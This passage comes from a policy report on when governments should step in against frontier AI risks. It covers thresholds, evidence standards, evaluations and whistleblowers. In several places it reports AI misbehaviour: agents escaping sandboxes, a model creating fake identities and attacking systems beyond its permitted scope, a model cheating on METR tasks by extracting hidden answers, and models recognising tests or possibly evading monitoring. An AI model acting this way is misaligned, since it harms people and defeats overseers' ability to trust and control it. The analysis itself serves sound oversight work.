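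Amodei adds that good practices spread through competition, in what he calls a "race to the top". He asks new employees to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's safety practices attracted them. After a few do, he writes, those companies almost always become more interested in the practices. His evidence is his own experience as an employer, but the idea is plausible because AI companies compete hard for a small number of researchers.

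The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, accepts that this happens but doubts that it is enough. He argues that Anthropic draws its rivals into the race by racing to build more powerful AI itself, and he considers even its safety standard "woefully inadequate". A company can copy the best practice in the industry and still leave a serious risk unaddressed.

Because company policies are flexible, a company can improve a test overnight, but it can also drop a commitment, as Anthropic did with its pledge to pause. Amodei now agrees that self-regulation is insufficient. According to Diario TI, he argues that a single company that refuses to comply could endanger the public, and he wants compliance to be mandatory, as it is in aviation and medicine. This is a notable concession because his company has relied heavily on voluntary measures, although Anthropic would also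 gain if the law forced its rivals to slow down with it.

### When a broken promise is deception

A voluntary promise can have legal consequences once a company makes it in public, because the FTC can treat a broken promise as deception. Under the agency's long-standing policy, a claim is deceptive if it is likely to mislead customers acting reasonably and matters to their decisions. The FTC does not have to prove that the company meant to mislead anyone.

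Suppose Larkfield advertises that it never releases a model until an outside laboratory has approved its filters. A water utility buys access because of that claim, but Larkfield had skipped the laboratory to meet a launch date. The FTC could bring a case even though no law required the approval, because Larkfield told its customers something false that influenced what they bought.

The agency has used this approach against technology companies for years. In 2012 it finalized an order against Facebook over broken privacy promises, and in 2019 Facebook agreed to pay $5 billion to settle charges that it had violated the order. The agency's questions to OpenAI and Anthropic about their marketing suggest it may be considering similar cases against them.

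The Facebook case also shows how slow the remedy can be. The FTC usually cannot fine a company for a first deceptive claim, so it obtains an order and then seeks penalties if the company breaks it. In 2021 the Supreme Court made it harder for the agency to recover customers' money, ruling in *AMG Capital Management v. FTC* that a provision it had often used for this purpose did not allow it. An order could make Larkfield keep its promises in future, but it would come long after an attacker had used the code.

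Vague promises are also hard to enforce. If a company says only that it "believes" it "should" have good controls, a court could find almost nothing false in that statement. The December milestones are more useful here, because a company that falsely announced it had hired an auditor would plainly be misstating a fact. A company can also avoid breaking a promise by openly changing it first. Anthropic's February revision would therefore be hard to attack as deception, at least for customers who signed up afterward.

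Most importantly, the FTC would judge whether a company told the truth, not whether its model was safe. If Larkfield admitted that its model could write attack code and sold it anyway, it would have deceived nobody, but the people who drink the water would be in just as much danger. Relying on this remedy alone would also favor developers that publish the least, because they make fewer promises that they could break. California avoids part of this problem by requiring developers to publish a framework.

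| | Company policy | Joint pledge | Binding rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who sets it? | The developer, which can also rewrite it | Several developers, often with a government's encouragement | A legislature, or a regulator acting under a law |
| Who checks it? | The developer's staff and any evaluators it invites | Under the 2026 accord, an internal team, an auditor the company hires and its board | A public authority or a court, often relying partly on the developer's records |
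| What follows a breach? | Criticism, loss of staff or customers, and possibly a deception case | The same, plus pressure from the other signers and the government | Whatever the law provides, such as a fine or an order to fix or stop |
| Does it bind firms that do not sign? | No | No | Yes, if they meet the coverage threshold and the authority can reach them |

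## What kinds of threshold can trigger intervention?

Lawmakers can choose among five kinds of trigger for intervention: the size of a model or its developer, the model's capabilities, an estimate of the risk, an incident, and the developer's conduct. A conduct trigger suits unaddressed risks best, because it concerns what the developer did after learning of the danger. But it also needs a test of how serious the danger is and a deadline for dealing with it. Any trigger has to work before a developer publishes a model's weights.

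### Computing power and revenue

Training compute is the amount of arithmetic used to train a model. Models trained with more compute have tended to be more capable, and more capable models can do more harm, so compute is an indirect indicator of risk. Developers can estimate it before training, when there is no model to test yet. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung, 2024) recommends using compute only as a first filter, to identify models that deserve closer scrutiny.

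Two training-compute thresholds recur in laws and bills. The European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high impact capabilities" if its training took more than 10<sup>25</sup> operations. The Act's testing and reporting duties then apply. President Biden's executive order of October 2023, since revoked, set the threshold at 10<sup>26</sup> operations and required developers of models above it to notify the government and report their red-teaming results.

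Neither threshold marks a point where danger begins. Outside estimates suggest that GPT-4, the leading model when officials settled on both thresholds in 2023, took roughly 2 × 10<sup>25</sup> operations to train. The European threshold therefore covered the best models already on sale, while the American one was about five times GPT-4's total and would cover only the next generation. Both exempted nearly all other developers. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) counts this as a strength, because only a few companies can do such training runs, and only once or twice a year.

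There is much less agreement on how much compute is too dangerous to allow. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) compares proposals for international agreements. Four of the proposals would ban training above a fixed number of operations, with limits ranging from 10<sup>24</sup> to 10<sup>27</sup>, a thousandfold difference.

Efficiency gains weaken any fixed compute threshold. *The Closing Window* (2026) cites estimates that the compute needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. Suppose a dangerous capability takes 10<sup>26</sup> operations today. At the slow rate, 10<sup>25</sup> would be enough in a little over two years, and at the fast rate, in about seven months. The authority would have to keep lowering its threshold, and the policy would fail altogether if one consumer graphics chip were enough to train such a model.

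A fixed compute threshold also covers more and more ordinary models as training compute grows. According to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026), the compute used to train frontier models has doubled about every six months. The European Commission can update its threshold without a new vote of the full Parliament, according to *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025). Developers can also stay below a threshold by distilling a larger model or by splitting training across reporting boundaries, and no regulator has an independent technical way to check the figures they report.

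Revenue is an even weaker sign of danger. It shows whether a company can afford to comply, which makes it useful for exempting start-ups. But a laboratory that is funded by investors or gives its weights away may have almost no revenue, and a company that doubles its sales might cross a revenue threshold without any change to its model.

### Dangerous capability

A capability threshold describes something a model can do, such as helping a novice make a known biological weapon. Capabilities indicate danger more directly than compute does and are easier to test than risk, so Koessler and colleagues see capability thresholds as the main trigger for extra safeguards.

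The most important example so far is OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI has two capability levels for cybersecurity, High and Critical. A model is Critical if it meets either of two conditions:

- Without human help, it can find and exploit unknown flaws of every severity in many well-defended critical systems.
- Given only a general goal, it can devise and carry out new kinds of attack on well-defended targets.

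On August 7, 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out this level for Astra. It confirmed the designation on September 1 in *Path to Astra* (2026). Astra had scored 100% on a test of turning known flaws into working attacks. Because Astra might have seen those flaws in training, OpenAI built a new test from 20 serious flaws disclosed more recently in V8, the software that runs JavaScript in the Chrome browser. During that test, Astra found and used two previously unknown flaws. In expert-led tests, it broke out of a well-defended browser to run commands on the host computer, and gained full control of a well-defended operating system.

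These results are alarming, but extrapolating from them to "many" critical systems takes some judgment. OpenAI's rules allow for that, since the company decides based on all the available evidence rather than a single score. The finding is believable partly because it cost OpenAI time and money, although claiming to have the most capable hacking model also promotes the company.

The strictest consequence was for OpenAI itself, whose *Preparedness Framework* (2025) requires safeguards for a Critical model during development, even if the company never releases it. Until OpenAI has specified what those safeguards must achieve, it is supposed to "halt further development". During its August pause, OpenAI stopped the Astra work that did not meet its new security controls but continued smaller-scale training. It could argue that it had not yet confirmed the Critical level, or that the controls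 it was introducing were the required standard. An outsider can't easily tell whether this was a halt, a partial halt or an exception.

OpenAI also wrote in 2025 that it expected to update the framework before any model became Critical. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) shows that the company was still planning the revision on August 18.

The finding did not require the federal government to act. Morrison Foerster explains that under the June executive order, even the developer of a "covered frontier model" does not have to give the government access. OpenAI volunteered to work with government agencies on testing Astra, but the order would not have forced it to share the results.

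A company that sets its own threshold can also change it. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)*, from 2023, allowed the company to deploy a model only if its risk scored "medium" or below with safeguards in place. The 2025 version dropped the "medium" level. OpenAI now asks whether safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. A committee of its leaders advises top management, which decides.

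Vague wording is another weakness. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) criticizes phrases such as "meaningful uplift" (help toward building a weapon) because nobody has defined them precisely enough to enforce consistently. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) suggests a good test for any threshold, which is whether several evaluators with the same resources would reach the same answer.

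Even a precise capability threshold does not measure how likely harm is. The danger from a model that can write attack code also depends on how many people want to use it for attacks, whether they can get access to it, and how well their targets defend themselves.

### Estimated risk

To use a risk threshold, an authority decides in advance how likely it will allow a given harm to be, then compares an estimate of that likelihood with the limit. Koessler and colleagues found three main ways to set the limit. Regulators can base it on risks people already accept in daily life, such as driving. They can copy a limit from another industry or country, which most seem to do. Or they can weigh costs against benefits, which few have done systematically.

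Many regulators set an upper limit, above which a risk is unacceptable, and a lower limit, below which it is broadly acceptable. Between the two, the operator must reduce the risk until further measures would cost grossly more than they are worth. This rule is known as ALARP, for "as low as reasonably practicable".

Some limits become stricter for larger accidents. The Dutch nuclear regulator allows an annual probability of 10<sup>−5</sup>/N<sup>2</sup> for an accident that kills 10 × N people. For ten deaths, N is 1 and the limit is one in 100,000. For 1,000 deaths, N is 100 and the limit is one in a billion, which is 10,000 times lower for 100 times as many deaths.

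Suppose ten groups a year try to poison a city's water, and a successful attack would kill 1,000 people. Without Larkfield's model, each group has a 1 in 100,000 chance of success. With it, each has an 11 in 100,000 chance. The model therefore adds 10 in 100,000 per group, or about 1 in 1,000 a year across all ten. At 1,000 deaths per successful attack, that is one additional expected death a year.

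Larkfield then installs a filter that blocks 99% of requests for the code. If each group tries once, the added risk falls to 1 in 100,000 a year. But a group that tries 100 times, with an independent 1% chance of success each time, has a 63% chance of getting the code. The table compares these results with two official limits for accidents that kill 1,000 people, both cited by Koessler and colleagues.

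| Situation | Added chance of an attack per year | British limits for transporting dangerous substances | Swiss limits for fixed installations and tunnels |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 1 in 1,000 | Unacceptable | Unacceptable |
| Filter, one try per group | 1 in 100,000 | Between the two limits | Unacceptable |
| Filter, 100 tries per group | About 1 in 1,600 | Unacceptable | Unacceptable |

The British limits are 1 in 10,000 and 1 in a million, while the Swiss ones are 1 in a billion and 1 in 100 billion. At the risk in the second row, Larkfield could keep selling its model under the British limits if it took every reasonable further precaution. Under the Swiss limits, the same risk would be 10,000 times too high. The choice of limit is therefore a political decision. Koessler and colleagues argue that regulators can make it more legitimately than companies can, because the public bears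 the harm.

The estimate is also uncertain. If there were 100 groups instead of ten, every figure in the table would be about ten times worse. An intelligence agency might know the number of groups, but Larkfield knows more about its model, so neither could produce a good estimate alone. Larkfield would also have a reason to choose low numbers.

Later research has tried to make such estimates less arbitrary. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) gives a six-step method for turning evidence such as test scores into a figure for expected annual damage. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) applies it to cyberattacks. The researchers first estimate the damage that attackers do with little or no AI. Experts then judge how a model with a given test score would change the number of attacks, their chance of success and the value of the targets.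 The Larkfield example changes only the chance of success, so it would understate the risk if the model also encouraged more groups to try. Numerical forecasts are easier to improve because they can be shown to be wrong, but the method still depends heavily on expert opinion.

Another difficulty is choosing the baseline for measuring added risk. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (Ziosi, Plueckebaum et al., 2026) reports that developers variously compare a new model with human performance, an earlier state of the world, their own previous model or a rival's. If each release can add 10% to the risk of the previous one, risk can reach about 2.6 times its original level after ten releases, even though no single increase looks alarming. Comparing every release with the same fixed baseline would reveal the total increase.

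Companies could also stay under a threshold by dividing the risk into small enough parts. American rocket-launch rules once set separate limits of 30 in a million for debris, toxic release and blast. Regulators later replaced them with one limit of 100 in a million for all three combined. If the law gave Larkfield separate limits for water plants, power grids and hospitals, its total risk could be much higher than any one of those limits.

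Few developers have set a limit on how much risk they will accept. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) scores one developer at 25% for describing its risk tolerance, because readers have to infer it from the developer's capability thresholds.

For now, Koessler and colleagues advise using risk limits mainly to set capability thresholds. If there are ten groups and the upper limit is 1 in 10,000 a year, a model could add at most 1 in 100,000 to each group's chance of success. Testers could then look for the skill level at which a model would exceed that. This seems the best use of rough estimates, since an error would lead officials to misplace a threshold but would not by itself shut down a product.

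### Incidents and near misses

An incident trigger requires no forecast, because officials can investigate something that has already happened, such as the break-in at Hugging Face. This makes it the easiest trigger to defend in public, and the AI Kill Switch Act relies on it.

The obvious weakness of a trigger that counts only deaths or damage is that somebody may already have been hurt by the time it is met. The amount of harm also depends partly on luck. If an agent escapes its sandbox, the sandbox is equally faulty whether the agent reaches an empty server or a hospital's, but this trigger would treat the two cases differently. A law that also covered near misses could have applied to OpenAI's agents in May, before they attacked anyone.

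Near misses are common, though, and most are minor. If each one let officials halt a model, companies would have a strong reason not to record them. It would be better for a near miss to require a report and an investigation, and to trigger stronger powers only if the investigation finds a serious danger. The reports would also ease the shortage of data that makes risk estimates so poor. In *Trust but Verify*, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) likewise see California's law as a way to produce evidence for later policy.

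Developers can also deliberately create near misses in tests. After the July attack, OpenAI gave its models very hard hacking problems and placed tempting targets around them. Without its usual safeguards, GPT-5.6 Sol went after those targets in 56% of the tests, while Astra never did. Astra's result is encouraging, but models can often recognize a test, so good behavior in one is weaker evidence than bad behavior.

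### Conduct

A conduct trigger depends on what the developer did. Officials could act if a company refused to fix a confirmed flaw, broke its own safety framework or hid test results. These cases closely match the definition of an unaddressed risk, which also depends on what the developer knew and did.

By the time OpenAI confirmed that Astra was Critical, it had disclosed the possibility, delayed some training and added safeguards. Another company might make the same finding, tell nobody and release the model anyway. A trigger based on capability alone would apply to both companies, while a conduct trigger would apply only to the second.

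California already uses conduct as a threshold in a limited way, by requiring large developers to follow the frameworks they publish. OpenAI names its *Frontier Governance Framework*, not its Preparedness Framework, as its framework under California law. The highest cyber tier in the *Frontier Governance Framework* has almost the same wording as the Preparedness Framework's Critical tier. For that tier, OpenAI mainly commits not to deploy a model whose remaining risk is unacceptable, but its promise to halt development is in the Preparedness Framework. California might therefore find it easier to enforce the commitment on deployment than the promise to halt development.

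A threshold based only on a developer's conduct would cover too many cases. Suppose Larkfield promises to publish its test results within 30 days and takes 40. It has broken its framework but endangered nobody. A company may also have good reason to refuse a request. If Anthropic is right that the flaw in Fable 5 was minor, it could reasonably have declined to withdraw the model. Adding a severity test would keep officials from using their strongest powers in such cases. The test could use a capability threshold, a risk limit or a harm figure like those in the state laws and federal bills.

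The law needs to set a deadline because few companies will openly refuse. If it sets no date and Larkfield postpones the repair until its next model, officials have to argue about whether this is a refusal. A deadline also protects the developer from demands like the 90-minute one that Anthropic's source described.

In Larkfield's case, the researcher reports the flaw on March 1. By March 10, an independent evaluator confirms that the code works on plants now in service. The law then gives the company seven days to block the topic and 90 days to repair the model. If the topic is still unblocked on March 18, officials can act without proving what Larkfield's managers intended.

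The law needs a duty to test models, to cover companies that never look for flaws. Another company may cooperate fully but not know how to make its model safe. It has done nothing wrong, but the public is still in danger, so in that case capability or risk alone has to be enough to trigger intervention.

### The stage at which each trigger can work

A trigger is useful only if it is met while officials can still prevent the harm. Whether they can depends on how far along the model is in development or deployment.

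| Trigger | Training | Internal deployment | Release on the developer's servers | Publication of the weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Computing power or revenue | Can flag a run before it starts | Can show which models to inspect | Can show which models to test | Can require tests before publication |
| Capability | Works if the developer tests unfinished versions | Works if tests come before staff use | Works well | Works if testers assume that users will remove safeguards |
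| Estimated risk | Very rough | Rough, since harm depends on an escape, theft or insider misuse | Works best, with data on real use | Must leave out safeguards on the developer's servers |
| Incident | Works for escapes during training or testing | Works if the developer has to report it | Works, because the developer can switch the model off | Too late for the published model |
| Conduct | Works if the developer's duties cover training | Works if officials can see internal records | Works well | Works only if the deadline comes before publication |

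Internal deployment is the easiest stage to overlook. The voluntary review in the June executive order happens before a model goes to trusted partners, so it would not cover a model that stays inside the company, like the one behind most of the Hugging Face attack. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* covers internal use only "in some cases", when a model might get around human oversight.

Harm at this stage can also happen too fast for an outside authority to stop. Under its August rules, OpenAI aims to raise an alert within 30 minutes of detecting worrying behavior by a model. Staff then have another 30 minutes to show that it is a false alarm. If they can't, they are expected to pause the work. A government could not investigate and issue an order within an hour, so it would have to require such controls in advance and treat a failure to maintain them as the trigger for intervention.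 OpenAI estimates that its monitoring adds roughly 20% to the computing cost of the activity it covers.

A mistaken release is easier to correct when the model runs on the developer's own servers, because the developer can withdraw it within hours, as Anthropic did with Fable 5. An authority can therefore allow such a release on incomplete evidence, provided it can quickly restrict the model if something goes wrong.

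Publishing the weights removes that option. Many of Astra's protections, including the filters and the monitoring that can stop a task, run on OpenAI's systems and would not come with a downloaded copy. That would leave only the model's own training to refuse, and in OpenAI's jailbreak tests Astra still failed to refuse 8.5% of forbidden cyber requests. Someone with the weights could also retrain the model to stop refusing. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework therefore treats publishing a model's weights as a change that can require a new assessment, and says testers should try such retraining first.

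After a developer publishes a model's weights, government can still help defenders. The June order directs the Treasury to set up a clearinghouse for finding software flaws and distributing fixes, which could reduce the damage from a model that can no longer be withdrawn. Officials can also penalize the developer or restrict its next model. To stop the published model, they would have had to act on test results or the developer's conduct before anyone downloaded it.

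## How strong must the evidence be before government acts?

Government should have stronger evidence for measures that are more burdensome or harder to undo. A credible report of a serious flaw is reason enough to demand a developer's records. Before halting a model, officials should normally have an independent test that confirms the flaw and good reason to think no milder measure would work. They may have to act on weaker evidence when a developer is about to do something irreversible, such as publishing a model's weights, because by the time they had proof, no measure would help much.

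### The evidence dilemma

Bengio and colleagues describe the choice between acting early and acting late as an "evidence dilemma". AI models improve quickly, but evidence about their risks emerges slowly and is hard to assess. A government that acts too early may entrench rules that don't work, but one that waits for conclusive data may leave the public exposed to serious harm.

Companies themselves sometimes act on weak evidence. In 2025, several released new models with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons, although nobody had shown that they would. The companies could accept this precaution because they could still sell the models.

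People who call for "evidence-based AI policy" hold governments to a stricter standard. In 2024, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed SB 1047, an AI safety bill, saying that the approach to AI had to rest on empirical evidence and science. The same year, Rishi Bommasani and 16 other researchers argued that policymakers should have strong evidence of a risk before pursuing "highly committal policy". This caution is reasonable, since a ban based on a guess can take away a useful product without making anyone safer.

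In *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025) quote both and reply that demanding proof first favors delay. Companies hold much of the evidence and choose what to publish. Microsoft, for example, never published a report on what went wrong when its Bing Chat threatened users in 2023. Tobacco and fossil-fuel companies used calls for more research to delay regulation for years. A clean safety record can also mislead. The space shuttle *Challenger* flew nine successful missions before the launch that destroyed it. Even if every launch had carried the same risk, nine consecutive successes would have been statistically compatible with a failure rate as high as 28%.

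Casper and colleagues distinguish substantive rules, which limit what developers may do with their systems, from process rules, which govern how they go about it. In the food industry, a ban on an ingredient is a substantive rule, and a required nutrition label is a process rule. They accept that poor scientific understanding can justify postponing a substantive rule. But it is a reason to adopt process rules sooner, because registration, risk assessments and incident reports produce the missing evidence. California moved in this direction after the veto. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) applied the evidence dilemma to state policy, and the law that followed, SB 53, mostly requires documents and reports.

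The two camps agree on more than their slogans suggest. Bommasani's group also called for model evaluations and incident reporting, though Casper and colleagues complain that the group gave regulators no particular role in either. Their disagreement over costly measures against a grave but uncertain danger is harder to resolve. Casper and colleagues set no standard of evidence for such measures, and close by quoting a former tobacco-company scientist who thought governments should do whatever is "reasonable in the circumstance".

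### A break-even rule

A short calculation can make "reasonable" more precise. Let p be the probability of the harm if government does nothing, and H the size of the harm. Let e be the share of the harm that a measure would prevent, and C the cost of the measure, including any benefits that users lose. Doing nothing leaves an expected loss of p × H. The measure reduces that loss by p × H × e, so it is worth taking when:

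p × H × e > C

Dividing both sides by H × e gives the break-even probability, C / (H × e). Suppose Larkfield's flaw could cause $1 billion of harm at water plants, and restricting the dangerous use would cost $50 million and prevent half of that harm. The break-even probability is then $50 million divided by $500 million, or 10%.

| Measure against a $1 billion harm | Cost | Share of harm prevented | Break-even probability |
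|---|---|---|---|
| Demand for information | $500,000 | 5% | 1% |
| Restriction of the dangerous use | $50 million | 50% | 10% |
| Halt of the whole model | $400 million | 80% | 50% |
| Restriction after the weights are public | $50 million | 1% | None (the formula gives 500%) |

A demand for information prevents harm only indirectly, by prompting a repair or a stronger order, so the table lists its effect as small. It still needs much less evidence than a restriction because it imposes so little burden.

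Officials should compare a halt with the next milder measure as well as with doing nothing. In this example, the halt costs $350 million more than the restriction and prevents another 30% of the harm, a benefit worth at most $300 million. The restriction is therefore the better choice even if the harm is certain. If the harm were $10 billion, the halt would be the better choice once the probability of the harm passed about 12%.

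Better evidence can also change the decision. Suppose officials put the probability that a flaw is dangerous at 5%. Restricting the model at once would cost $50 million and prevent an expected $25 million of harm. For $1 million, they could first run a test that detects 90% of real dangers and raises a false alarm for 20% of harmless flaws. In 1,000 such cases, 50 dangers would be real, and the test would detect 45 of them and raise 190 false alarms. An alarm would therefore raise the probability of danger from 5% to 45 in 235, or about 19%, which is enough to justify the restriction even though about four in five alarms would be false.

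The rule works less well when nobody can estimate p. Casper and colleagues quote Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, two Princeton researchers, who argue that estimating the probability of a catastrophe from artificial general intelligence is not meaningful because there are no past data to calibrate the estimate. This matters less for smaller harms, since officials need to know only whether p is above 10%. But if the harm were $1 trillion, the restriction would break even at 0.01%, and no expert can reliably tell a probability of 0.01% from one of 0.001%. Anyone could also justify almost any measure by imagining a large enough disaster. Officials should therefore have evidence of a specific route to harm, such as code that works on a real system, before they rely on this calculation.

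An error about e can matter just as much. Anthropic's tests, which are disputed, found that other public models could already produce the exploit code at issue in June. If that is correct, restricting Fable 5 prevented almost none of the harm, and no value of p would have justified it.

The rule has a different problem with irreversible harm, because it compares acting now with never acting and leaves out the option to wait. Waiting is often sensible for a model on Larkfield's own servers. But if the company plans to publish the weights next week, a restriction that would be worth imposing today at any probability above 10% would not be worth imposing a month later at any probability. A 30-day delay in publication would preserve the option to restrict the model. If the delay cost $5 million and allowed a reliable test, it would be worth ordering at any probability above about 1%.

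### Matching the standard of proof to the measure

The probability of harm is different from the standard of proof. After careful tests, an authority might be almost certain that Larkfield's flaw creates a 10% chance of a poisoned water supply. If a statute made officials prove that an attack was more likely than not, they could not impose the restriction until the probability passed 50%, five times the break-even figure. A better statute would require them to prove facts, such as that the code works on plants now in service, and would specify how much risk is too much.

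Anthropic's draft bill does not make clear how strong the evidence must be. It requires a "present or impending" risk for a stop order, and Wiblin, in *Being a pain in the ass to (or in) AI companies*, doubts whether a credible 10% chance of human extinction within a year would qualify. Even if extinction counted as only $1 trillion of harm, a halt that cost $10 billion and prevented half of that harm would break even at a 2% chance of extinction. Wiblin also objects that the government would have to prove that no less restrictive measure would work. The Larkfield figures give that requirement some support, but the requirement could cause a dangerous delay if officials had to try each milder measure first.

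American law already has several standards of proof that could fit different measures.

| Measure | Suitable standard | What would meet it in Larkfield's case |
|---|---|---|
| Demand for information, or a test of a suspected flaw | Reasonable suspicion: specific facts that point to a serious flaw | The outside researcher's transcripts |
| Short restriction or delay | Probable cause: a fair probability that the flaw is real and serious | A second expert repeats her steps and gets code that appears to work |
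| Order to fix, or a lasting restriction | More likely than not | An independent evaluator runs the code successfully on software that plants use |
| Halt | Clear and convincing evidence | Repeated tests, and evidence that blocking the topic does not work |
| Fine | More likely than not that the company broke a binding duty | Dated records of a missed deadline |

The reasonable suspicion standard in the first row is stricter than current practice. In *United States v. Morton Salt* (1950), the Supreme Court allowed agencies to investigate a company just to check that it was obeying the law. That looser standard suits routine reports that every large developer has to file, but reasonable suspicion would protect a single company from repeated searches by a hostile official. A short restriction can require less evidence than a lasting one because a mistake does less harm and officials can gather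 more evidence while it is in force.

When the evidence is evenly balanced, the result depends on who has to prove the case. The *International AI Safety Report* (2025) describes systems that require safeguards when new evidence of risk appears, and others that make developers provide evidence of safety before release. Anthropic's draft puts the burden of proof on the government. According to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026), Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would put more of it on developers by requiring approval before they release advanced models.

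Developers hold most of the evidence, which is a good reason to make them produce it. But nobody can prove that a model has no dangerous abilities. OpenAI acknowledges in its *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) that the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings. A fair compromise would be to require developers to pass a defined set of tests and the government to prove any danger those tests do not cover.

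### How far to trust tests and trials

A government institute can test a model without relying on the developer's account. In September 2026, the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported that GPT-6 Astra had completed a supply-chain attack in 29.2% of simulated runs, planting malicious code in software that other people build on. GPT-5.6 Sol did so in 6.3% of runs and GPT-5.5 in none, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026). Astra created fake identities to deceive developers and still carried out some attacks after AISI rewrote the instructions to say that only the listed local systems were in scope.

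AISI had switched off the filters meant to block such attacks, so 29.2% is not the rate to expect from the public version. Astra may also have behaved differently because it noticed signs of a simulation. In a separate test on the live internet, AISI found that agents had taken unauthorized action against real people and organizations in 10 of 122 runs. This shows that such behavior can occur outside a simulation, but the models responsible were Mythos 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, so it does not show how often Astra would do it.

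In OpenAI's own tests, by contrast, Astra was less likely than Sol to violate security and safety restrictions overall. This finding and AISI's could both be right, since a model can behave better on average but worse in one kind of task. AISI's result would justify demanding OpenAI's test data and checking its filters. A halt would require evidence that the attacks get past those filters.

A December test by AISI had flaws that could make AI models look either more or less capable than they are. Both GPT-6 Astra and the newer GPT-6.2 Astra broke into a simulated company network in every run they completed, according to Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026). A setup mistake had given the models a better starting position than AISI intended, and no human defenders were watching. But Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test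 in five hours* reports that larger budgets or human guidance might have improved the results, which AISI said showed only the models' minimum abilities. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre cautioned that the test did not prove that AI can reliably break into any well-protected organization, but it still told companies to treat cyber-risk analyses from 2025 or earlier as outdated. That was sensible, because such advice does little harm if the test turns out to have exaggerated the danger.

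Some results depend on how the evaluator scores the model's attempts. METR measures a model's "time horizon", the time skilled humans take on tasks that the model has a 50% chance of completing. When METR (2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol, the model often cheated, for example by extracting hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

| How METR treats cheating | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
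|---|---|---|
| As failure, its standard method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| By discarding those attempts | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As success | More than 270 hours | Too long for the tasks to measure reliably |

METR did not regard any of these figures as robust. If a law restricted models with a time horizon above 100 hours, whether it covered Sol could depend entirely on the scoring method. Lawmakers who use such a measurement should specify the scoring method in advance and require a second kind of evidence. METR similarly relied on other benchmarks and the long-term trend to judge that Sol could not fully automate AI research.

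Randomized trials can measure what people achieve with a model. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, gave 153 people with little laboratory experience eight weeks to attempt tasks that represent the steps for building a virus from its genetic sequence. About half could use leading AI models and the internet, while the rest had only the internet. Four of the 77 people with AI completed the core tasks (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The difference was not statistically significant.

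The models may still have helped. So few people finished that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The group with AI did better on four of the five tasks. When the researchers pooled the results, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. They warned against using the trial as a worst-case estimate, partly because newer and more specialized models had already appeared. Britain's AISI was less reassuring in December 2025, when it reported that AI systems were helping non-experts succeed at lab work previously out of their reach, according to the Department for Science, Innovation & Technology's *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*.

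Hong and colleagues' trial is good evidence that the models of mid-2025 did not turn most novices into capable virologists, but weak evidence about what a determined group could do with the models of late 2026. It narrows the range of p for officials deciding whether to act, but does not bring p to zero.

Experts can also misjudge a flaw at first. In 2025, CAISI, the Commerce Department's testing center, found two vulnerabilities in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent and initially thought attackers could not use them. According to OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025), CAISI's team then combined them with another technique and took over the agent's session in about half of its attempts. When a company calls a flaw minor, as Larkfield might, an authority should ask whether anyone has tried combining it with others.

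### Whistleblowers and embedded evaluators

Tests show what a model can do, but insiders may know when managers learned of a danger and why they didn't address it. Speaking up can be expensive for them. *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) describes how the OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo risked nearly $2 million in equity in 2024 by refusing to sign a lifelong promise not to criticize the company. OpenAI backed down after press coverage. Ordinary whistleblower laws protect people who report violations of the law, so they offer little help to an employee who reports a danger that is still legal.

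California's SB 53 gives some AI employees specific whistleblower protection, but late amendments narrowed who qualifies, according to *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025). The law covers employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents, so a Larkfield salesperson who came across the flaw would probably not qualify.

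The federal AI Whistleblower Protection Act, still pending in November, would protect current and former employees and contractors who report what they reasonably believe to be a violation or security vulnerability. According to Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026), a violation includes a company's failure to respond appropriately to a specific danger to public safety, which is close to the definition of an unaddressed risk. Reasonable belief is a suitable standard for protecting employees, who can rarely see enough to prove the danger. It is too weak to justify a halt, since an insider may know only part of the story or have a grievance. Officials can use an insider's report to decide which records to demand.

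Embedded evaluators can check more than a single employee can. METR argues that ordinary pre-release tests cannot establish whether a model has learned to evade monitoring, because doing so requires deep access to a company's internal systems. A fall in observed misbehavior could mean that a model has become safer or that it has become better at hiding its misbehavior.

Access does not guarantee independence, though. METR evaluated GPT-5.6 Sol under a confidentiality agreement, and OpenAI had to approve the published post. METR reports that it changed no conclusions at OpenAI's request, but OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions about risk that relied on private information. METR therefore warns the public not to treat the evaluation as robust formal oversight. Anthropic's draft bill would require registered evaluators to report an imminent risk to the Commerce Department within 72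 hours, according to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026). A developer would find it much harder to block a report that the law requires.

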